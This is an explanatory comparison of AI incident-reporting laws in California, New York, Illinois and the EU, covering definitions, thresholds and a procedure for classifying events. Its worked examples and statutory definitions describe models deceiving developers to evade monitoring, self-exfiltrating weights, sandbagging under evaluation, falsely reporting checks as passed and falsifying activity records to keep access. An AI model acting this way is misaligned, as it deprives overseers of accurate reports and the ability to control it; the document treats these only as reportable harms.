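# Reporting AI incidents under several laws: differing definitions and equivalence clauses

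## Which laws require AI incident reports, and from whom

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after one of its AI models or systems has caused serious harm or behaved in a way that points to serious danger. The European Union has required these reports from developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. Each law has its own definition of the event that triggers a report, which the EU calls a "serious incident" and the three American states call a "critical safety incident". A developer that offers one model in all these places must therefore work out which definitions an event meets and which authorities to notify.

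### What the reports are for

Lawmakers justify incident reporting first as early warning. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature called timely reporting essential for informing public authorities of ongoing and emerging risks, so that the government can "monitor, assess, and respond" if threatening capabilities emerge in an advanced model. New York's legislators used almost the same wording but mentioned only monitoring. California and Illinois both send the reports to an agency that handles emergencies, which suits early warning. New York sends them to its financial regulator, which supervises companies but does not run disaster response.

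The reports can also be used for enforcement. In Illinois, a company must send its report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. New York's receiving office must consider forwarding reports to that state's attorney general. Because a report may reach the official who can sue the company, companies presumably have some reason to read the definitions narrowly. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, so the authority may still learn of an incident that a company doesn't report.

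Incident reports can also be used to learn from incidents, though this takes longer. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed and figures pooled. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029. All three states exempt the underlying reports from their public-records laws, so these summaries may be most of what outside researchers ever see. If incidents are rare, people may not learn much from pooled, anonymous summaries. The EU approach puts more weight on causes. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and maintains a guide to these laws, companies that follow the EU's voluntary code must include a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events in their reports.

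### Why one event can call for several reports

Whether these laws apply depends mainly on the company and its model, and much less on where the harm occurs. New York's act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which includes any model that New Yorkers can use. The EU duty applies to companies that offer a model on the European market. The duties in all three state laws are cumulative, so a company that has met an obligation under another law must still meet the state's requirements unless a specific exception applies. A later section covers the main exception, which is for certain federal rules.

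Suppose a large developer loses control of a model in February 2027 and somebody dies. If the event meets each law's definition, the company must report it to five offices under four laws: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and one in Brussels. These offices have no general duty to share reports with one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between the states.

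### The three state laws

The California, New York and Illinois statutes share most of their vocabulary, so a few definitions cover all three. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as versions of one template that has become a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

A *foundation model* is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can push an existing model over the threshold. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates,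 had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but in all three states only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, face a civil penalty for failing to report. A well-funded start-up with few sales could train a frontier model and have to file the same reports as Google, but face no fine under these acts for not filing them.

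*Catastrophic risk* is the concept on which much of the rest depends. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
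- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so it cannot by itself meet the $1 billion threshold. A critical safety incident is any of four kinds of event, which the next section describes. Some are defined by reference to catastrophic risk, and some require only a single death or injury.

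**California.** SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. It grew out of a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in the 2024 session before convening a working group of experts to craft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and CalMatters (2025) reported that it would apply from 1 January 2026. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The group of companies that must report could change, because the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year and recommend updates. The first review is due by 1 January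 2027.

**New York.** The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with "safety incident" as its reportable event. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Those changes were made through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises a law just enacted. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, dates the amendment's signing to 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on California's, so anything written about RAISE before 2026 probably describes provisions that never took effect.

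The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires reports to go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services from 1 January 2027. A large developer's first violation can cost it up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The office can also add reporting requirements by rule, including for information that emerges after an incident, a power that California did not give to its own agency. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with named contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

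**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers to report incidents to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. The penalties match New York's.

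Incident reporting under the Illinois act begins on 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The Illinois General Assembly set a later date, in 2028, only for the published safety framework and for an annual independent audit that neither of the other two states requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary could be read as saying that incident reporting also begins in 2028, because it lists reporting in a sentence that opens with that date. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports, and incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor would therefore examine a company's written procedures for handling incidents but would not necessarily check whether the company had reported its incidents.

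### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers certain models, and Article 73 covers certain uses of AI. For both, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of several listed harms.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A *general-purpose AI model* displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to METR, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below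 it.

That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test. A company whose best model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations may therefore have to report incidents in the EU but not in California, New York or Illinois.

Providers of these models report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, several hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in any of the three states.

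Article 55 is brief, and most of the practical detail is in the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta has not. Companies that don't sign still have a duty to report, and METR points out that they must show by other adequate means that they comply. Signatories get a detailed procedure with fixed deadlines for each type of harm.

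Article 73 covers *high-risk AI systems*. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how much computing went into it. The category includes uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about access to education. It also includes AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or that is such a product itself. The system's provider must report, even if another company developed the underlying model, as when a software firm builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. An incident that spans several EU countries may therefore have to be reported to several authorities. Each member state sets the penalty for failing to report, because the Act's own schedule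 of fines for high-risk systems does not list Article 73.

Nobody has to report incidents under Article 73 yet. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For at least the first eleven months of 2027, a frontier developer will have to consider three state laws and Article 55.

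| Regime | Reportable event | Who reports | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
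| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | European AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |

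### China, South Korea and Japan

The main East Asian laws contain no close equivalent. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers above a computing threshold to run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to "safety accidents", and to submit the results of their safety work to the science ministry. It does not require a report on each event. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy, but it sets no penalties and does not require them to report incidents. China requires some reporting, under narrower rules. Providers of public generative AI services must tell regulators about illegal content they discover, and since 1 November 2025 network operators, which include most AI companies, have had to report "cybersecurity incidents" above a certain severity. A model that deceived its developer without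 breaching a network or producing illegal content would probably fall outside both Chinese rules.

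## Comparing the definitions element by element

Each legal definition of a reportable AI event has five parts. It specifies what the event must involve (an AI system, a model, or the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training), what has to happen, how much harm has to follow, how closely the harm has to be connected to the AI, and whether events that harm nobody count. The European and American definitions use these parts in nearly opposite ways. In the EU, almost any failure of an AI system can qualify if it leads to one of the listed harms. In the three states, whether an event qualifies depends mostly on what kind of event it is, and a death caused by a model is not enough by itself.

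### The state definition

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident through four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs. An event has to fit only one of them:

- someone without authorisation accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights (exfiltration means taking them out of secure storage), and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
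- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and not in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's final text and the Illinois General Assembly's act repeat these limbs word for word, apart from numbering and punctuation.

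In all three states, theft of model weights is reportable under the weights category only if it results in injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and nobody was harmed, the developer would have nothing to report under that category. A lawyer might argue that the injury clause applies only to exfiltration, the last item in the list, so that unauthorized access would count without injury. That reading would require injury for the most serious item but not for the less serious ones, and the legislative history also points against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the concessions that legislators had made to the bill's opponents by September 2025, and one was to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee did not name the categories, but they were probably weight theft and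 loss of control, the only two with an injury clause.

Bodily injury to one person is enough to meet the harm threshold, and the statutes do not require the injury to be serious. Their definition of catastrophic risk does specify "serious injury", which suggests that the omission here is deliberate and that a broken finger would count. The word "bodily" probably excludes purely psychological harm.

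The harm threshold for the catastrophe limb comes from the definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage). Presumably a risk of that size materialises only when harm of that size occurs. The model must also have done one of the things listed in the definition. Property damage counts only under this limb. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data without hurting anyone, the event would not satisfy any of the three limbs that require harm.

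The deception limb requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer, so lying to users does not qualify. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count either, which lets developers run such tests without reporting each instance. The hardest condition to apply is "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The statutes set no baseline for the increase, and they already define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". A developer therefore has to judge whether an unmeasured risk has risen by a meaningful amount, which probably gives it more discretion than any other part of the definition.

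Identical wording may still produce different results in the three states. None of the statutes defines "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" or "bodily injury", so each state's agencies and courts will interpret these terms separately. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and presumably each state's own criminal law defines those crimes. An attempted blow can be an assault in California, and making someone fear a blow can be an assault in Illinois, but New York's assault offences generally require an actual injury. Such differences will rarely decide a case under the catastrophe limb, because its threshold is more than 50 victims. They could matter more under the deception limb, which concerns what the model might go on to do.

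California and Illinois encourage developers to voluntarily report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. New York's act has no such provision.

### How New York came to use California's definition

New York's legislators began with a definition that covered many more events. In the text they passed in June 2025, the State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a "safety incident" was either a known case of "critical harm" or an event of one of four kinds:

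- a frontier model behaving autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- "critical failure" of any technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

An event of these kinds did not have to injure anyone, but it counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's use, storage or release of the model. The harm also had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

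California enacted its definition in September 2025, while the New York bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature. She signed it in December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The chapter amendment she had negotiated with legislators then replaced the June definition with California's four-part one. Legislators introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026).

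The main loss was early warning. The June text applied a test of increased risk to four broad kinds of event. The final text applies a similar test only to deception and otherwise requires an injury. A developer in New York will therefore have no duty to report the theft or accidental release of weights if nobody is hurt, or the failure of a safety control if the model did not cause it by deceiving the developer. Unauthorised use of a model is no longer a reportable category.

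The final text also excludes some smaller models that the June text covered. The June text included models made by *knowledge distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The final text covers a distilled model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

In other respects the final definition is wider. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and added evading the control of a developer or user to the ways a catastrophe can come about. The June text also excluded most harm inflicted by a human who intervened between the developer and the victim, unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The final text requires only that the model contribute materially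 to the harm. It also extends the duty to all frontier developers, whereas the June text covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

The change probably means fewer reports overall. Thefts and control failures are likely to be far more common than disasters with dozens of victims, so removing them should cut more reports than the lower threshold for disasters adds.

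### Errors in published comparisons

Many companies will first read these definitions in a summary, and several summaries differ from the statutes. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* is a chart Gluck made for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, while the New York bill was awaiting signature. Gluck revised it after the governor signed the bill, but both versions contain the same mistakes about California's definition.

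The most important difference between the chart and the statute is in the loss-of-control limb, where the chart has "death or bodily injury, or loss of property". The statute doesn't mention property. A developer relying on the chart would think it had to report a runaway model that deleted a customer's files, but loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The chart also leaves exfiltration out of the weights limb. It omits the exception for evaluations from the deception limb, which would make many routine safety tests look reportable. In both of those limbs, the chart uses "foundation model" where the statute uses "frontier model", which would make California's voluntary reporting for less powerful models mandatory. Some of this wording may come from an earlier draft of the bill.

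The chart is also imprecise about catastrophic risk. It gives the thresholds as "50+" people and "at least $1 billion", while the statute requires more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. It includes any crime, but the statute lists only four. The earlier version calls California's threshold of 50 deaths "higher" than New York's threshold of 100, when it is lower.

The revised chart correctly states that the two laws now define critical safety incidents identically, but it adds that New York's RAISE Act requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. That phrase was in the June 2025 text but is not in the final definition.

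Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, leaves out something more serious, the amendment's new definition of a reportable event. That definition changes what a developer has to report more than any of the three changes the summary lists, which are a revenue test for large developers, lower penalties and a later start. The firm also says the 72-hour clock starts when a developer has reason to believe that a "safety incident" has occurred. The statute's term is always "critical safety incident", so a reader might wrongly conclude that a lesser category had survived. Axios reported that the act has incident reporting requirements for "both big and small models", but the duty applies to big and small developers, and only for frontier models.

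### The EU definition

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the way critical infrastructure is managed or operated;
- infringement of obligations in EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
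- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these words at length. It is a draft and applies only to reports on high-risk systems under Article 73, not to those on general-purpose models under Article 55. But both reporting duties use the same definition, so the guidance is useful evidence of how the Commission understands it. The Commission also wants its approach to match that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible. A later section covers the OECD's similar definitions.

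The Act doesn't define "incident". The Commission treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to meet the performance stated in the technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, unexpected behaviour and temporary downtime. Every widely used AI system has such problems, probably every day, so this part of the definition excludes very little, and which events qualify depends almost entirely on the list of harms.

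The Commission proposes a "but-for" test for causation, under which a failure caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The failure can cause harm through a human decision. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, the physician relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. The state definitions have no equivalent of "indirectly". They require that a weight breach "results in" injury or that a loss of control is "causing" it, and a court could read either phrase to include or exclude the physician's case.

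The Commission sets one limit on causation. The system's user must have been using it for its intended purpose, or misusing it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This limit works for a recruitment tool, which has one purpose, but would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything.

The Commission interprets some harms more strictly than others. Serious harm to health includes hospitalisation, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant life activities. Damage to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, as when replacing a substation would take years or lost patient records cannot be reconstructed. A power cut that engineers fixed overnight would not normally qualify, however many people it affected.

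For property, the Commission mainly considers whether the owner can still use the item for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €500 for a machine that cost €10,000. The Commission also wants providers to consider the wider scale and effects of the damage. California's property threshold is about two million times that €500 minimum.

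Fundamental rights are the least certain part of the Act's definition. Harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious", but the Act doesn't set that requirement for infringements of rights. Under a literal reading, unlawfully rejecting one job applicant could be a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that they don't need to act on. That is sensible policy, but the large-scale requirement is not in the Act itself, and a court might not accept it.

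Some law firms' summaries of the definition also need careful reading. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of a "high-risk AI system", but the term in Article 3(49) is just "AI system". Under the narrower wording, a general-purpose model could be involved in a serious incident only when it was part of a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool or medical device, and the separate duty in Article 55 would apply to much less.

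### A definition of system incidents in a duty about models

The duty in Article 55 falls on providers of models, but Article 3(49) defines serious incidents as incidents of AI *systems*. The Act treats a model as only a component of a system. For instance, the Claude chat application is a system, and the model it runs on is a component.

Recital 115 of the EU AI Act partly connects the two. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but are not themselves binding. This one describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". On that account, the model first contributes to an incident in some system, and the incident then leads to one of the listed harms. The word "development" also suggests that events before a model's release can count.

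A running model is almost always part of some system, which narrows the gap. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A research model running in its developer's test environment would seem to fit. The main difficulty is the theft of weights stored as a file, because copying the file doesn't make an AI system malfunction and doesn't necessarily lead to any of the listed harms.

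The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), adds an event of this kind. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for four groups of outcomes. Three repeat the harms in Article 3(49), with a note that harm to health can be mental or physical. The fourth is "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. The chapter defines (self-)exfiltration as an unauthorised actor or the model itself accessing or transferring weights or associated assets from secure storage.

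There is a good argument that a breach is reportable even if it harms nobody, though this depends on how the chapter fits with the Act. Measure 9.3 describes both a breach and a death as something the model's involvement "led to". A breach would hardly need its own category if it counted only when it also led to a death or another listed harm. The chapter also defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list, so other serious breaches, such as tampering with stored weights, could qualify.

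The opposing argument starts from the chapter's glossary, which gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation. This part of the chapter covers only "serious incidents", which the Act defines without mentioning cybersecurity. Each report must also describe "the resulting harm" and the victim or affected group, which implies that some harm occurred. On this view, the category only sets a deadline for breaches that already meet Article 3(49), such as an attack that permanently disables a power station.

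The Commission's draft test makes it difficult to avoid the problem by treating the theft of weights as serious harm to property, because a developer can still use its weights after someone copies them.

A company that has signed the chapter would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because it has made a specific commitment about breaches and the AI Office will judge whether it kept that commitment. A company that has not signed can argue much more strongly that the Act itself requires no report. The Commission's reporting template does not settle the question. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers can use the template to show compliance with Article 55, and its fields follow the information the Code requires.

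Commentators tend to overlook that the Code covers breaches but the Act's definition doesn't list them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists breaches alongside deaths and infrastructure failures without mentioning this difference. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the five-day deadline for breaches to the Act, but the deadline comes from the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay".

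The chapter also sets a looser requirement for causation. A signatory must report if it establishes that its model was directly or indirectly involved, or if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that there was a causal relationship.

### Three kinds of difference

The table compares the current definitions with the one that New York abandoned.

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | California, New York and Illinois | New York's June 2025 text (replaced) |
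|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the event involves | An AI system | A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | A frontier model or its weights | A frontier model, its weights or the controls on it |
| What must happen | Any incident or malfunction | Any involvement of the model in a listed outcome | Weight breach, catastrophe, loss of control, or deception of the developer | Critical harm, autonomous behaviour, weight theft or release, control failure, or unauthorised use |
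| Harm required | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible infrastructure disruption; infringement of rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | One death or bodily injury for a weight breach or loss of control; over 50 casualties or over $1 billion for a catastrophe; none for deception | At least 100 casualties or $1 billion for critical harm; none for the other kinds |
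| Link to the AI | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect, including reasonably likely links | "Results in" or "causing"; material contribution for a catastrophe | "Caused or materially enabled", for critical harm |
| Can an event without harm count? | No, though an infringement of rights obligations may involve no physical or financial loss | Arguably, for a cybersecurity breach | Yes, for deception that raises catastrophic risk | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk |

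Some of the differences are only in wording. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the state statutes would call this exfiltration, the Code self-exfiltration, and New York's June text an escape. If a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies, Californian officials would look for a "loss of control" and European ones for a "malfunctioning" that led to a death. These differences add little work for developers, whose staff can record the facts once and then describe them in each law's terms. Governments could make this easier by publishing a shared glossary, which would not require amending any statute.

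Cases in which one word refers to different events are more troublesome. In the state definition of catastrophic risk, a model carries out a "cyberattack" with no meaningful human oversight. In the Code, a cyberattack is a breach to which the model's involvement led, so an attack by criminals who direct the model at every step can count. The Code defines "deception" as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", whoever they are, and gives the example of a model that notices it is under evaluation and deliberately underperforms, but it does not make deception a reportable outcome. The state laws count only deception of the developer. Serious harm to one person's health is enough in the EU, while "serious injury" appears in the state laws only as part of a total of more than 50 casualties. A single tick-box for "cyberattack" or "deception" on a company's internal incident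 form would produce wrong answers under at least one law.

Some events fall under only one of the definitions, so a glossary could not remove the remaining differences. Only the EU definition covers large-scale discrimination, environmental damage, and property damage below $1 billion. It also covers a death or serious illness to which a model contributed while under control and doing what its user asked, which the state definition covers only if the casualties reach its threshold for a catastrophe. Only the state definition covers deception of a developer when nobody has been harmed, and it is the only one under which a minor physical injury is enough. The theft of weights without injury appears only in the Code, where its status is debatable. To bring these events under a common rule, a legislature or regulator would have to require reports that it currently does not.

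Many near misses fall outside all of the current definitions. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories may have to include near-miss data in a report, but only when the data are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that occurred. A developer whose safety controls failed several times in a year, without a breach, an injury or any deception by the model, would not have to report anything to the EU or to any of the three states.

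## Deciding whether one event is reportable under each law

A developer has to classify an event separately under each law, because one law may cover an event that another does not. The facts are the same under every law, so a developer can save work by establishing them first. The procedure below has four steps: establish the facts, identify the model or system, check the event against each law's elements in turn, and record the reasons.

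### A procedure for classifying an event

The developer begins with a plain account of what happened, free of the statutes' own terms. "The model sent false status messages to the monitoring team for six hours" is a fact. "The model used deceptive techniques" is a legal conclusion, and under the state laws it is only one part of a longer test. The account should cover:

- any deaths, injuries, damaged property and exposed data;
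- what the model did on its own, and what people had told it to do;
- whether the model misled its developer, and about what;
- whether a test was running, and what behaviour the developer had designed it to elicit.

The purpose of the test matters because the state laws excuse deception only in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Fixing the model quickly can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the incident's causes. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, software updates, edited log files and disabled monitoring tools may count as such alterations. Article 55 contains no such rule, but a frontier developer would still be wise to copy the logs before patching anything.

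The second step is to identify every model involved and its total training computation, because the EU's threshold is lower than the states'. The developer also needs to know whether each model is on the European market and whether it was running inside another company's product, since that company may have its own duty under Article 73.

The developer then takes each law separately and answers yes, no or unclear to each part of its definition. Under the state laws, one "no" rules out one of the four limbs, and the developer moves on to the next. For each "unclear", the developer should note the fact that would settle it. The developer can't wait for certainty, because the Illinois General Assembly requires a report once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and the EU's Code of Practice requires one when a signatory suspects a causal link with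 reasonable likelihood.

Finally, the developer records its reasons. An Illinois report must explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer already needs to set out its reasoning for any incident it reports there. A record is at least as useful when the developer decides an event isn't reportable, because if an injury comes to light months later, whoever reopens the file will need to know which element was missing.

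When it remains unclear whether an event is reportable, reporting is usually safer. According to act legal, the Commission has said that filing a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Illinois lets developers amend their reports as they learn more. A precautionary report may still reach an official who can sue, but a large developer also risks a penalty if it fails to file a required report.

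### Five stylised events

The table assumes that a large developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, offers it in the EU and has signed the safety chapter of the Code. It also treats Article 73 as in force, although the first duties under that article begin in December 2027.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU, Article 55 and the Code | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
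| Someone steals model weights and nobody is hurt | No | Unclear, but a signatory should report | No |
| One person dies after using a chatbot | Probably no | Unclear; yes if the chatbot probably contributed | Usually no |
| A model deceives its developer during internal use, outside any test | Unclear | No, unless a listed harm or a serious breach follows | No |
| An AI agent damages $50 million of property | No | Probably yes | Only if the agent is a high-risk system |
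| A hiring system discriminates unlawfully | No | Unclear; depends on the model's part in it | Yes, if the discrimination is large-scale |

The theft of weights fails the state test only because it has not injured anyone. If the thief later uses the model in a way that injures someone, the theft has arguably "resulted in" bodily injury, and the developer may have to report a theft it had earlier judged not reportable. In the EU, the answer depends on whether the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a sufficient ground for reporting by itself, which is unsettled.

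In the chatbot case, the main difficulty is deciding whether the chatbot led to the death, since a user could also die from an unrelated cause, such as a car crash. Under the Commission's draft test, the death counts if it would probably have been avoided without the system's failure, so the developer has to read the conversations and find out what the user did next. If the chatbot gave a dangerously wrong dose and the user took it, the death would meet that test.

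The event is probably still not reportable under state law, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A single death would be enough if the developer had lost control of the chatbot, and a lawyer could argue that this happens when a chatbot ignores its safety training. But that reading would count almost every failed safeguard as a loss of control, which legislators seem unlikely to have meant.

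Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot were a high-risk system. If it were also a medical device, the provider would use Article 73 to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device rules would cover the death.

Whether deception is reportable under state law depends partly on what the model was trying to achieve. If a coding model tells an engineer that its program passed every check when the model ran none, it has misled its developer, but not to get around controls or monitoring, so state law does not require a report. A model that falsifies its activity records to keep access it should have lost comes much closer to being reportable. The developer must then decide whether the episode reveals a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. The case for reporting is much stronger if the model is also good at cyberattacks or weapons design than if it could do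 little with the access.

The Illinois reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the legislators evidently had such cases in mind. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Illinois has a similar rule. Officials could therefore learn months later of an episode of deception that falls short of a critical safety incident, if the developer considers it in an assessment.

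The $50 million in damage is a twentieth of the state threshold. In the EU, it would usually be serious harm to property if the owner can no longer use what was damaged, but the answer also depends on the purchase price because of the Commission's 5% test. The damage would be 25% of the price of a $200 million factory, which passes the test, but 2.5% of the price of a $2 billion data centre, which fails. The draft's passage on property also omits data, which is perhaps what an AI agent is most likely to destroy.

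The state definition does not include hiring discrimination, however many applicants it affects. Under Article 73, large-scale hiring discrimination is one of the Commission's examples of a reportable incident, so the company that provides the recruitment tool has to report it. The developer of the underlying model may have to report separately under Article 55 if the bias came from the model and not from instructions or data that the tool's provider added. The developer may not find out about the bias unless its customer tells it, which is presumably why the Code requires signatories to inform the businesses and people who use their models about reporting channels.

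### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

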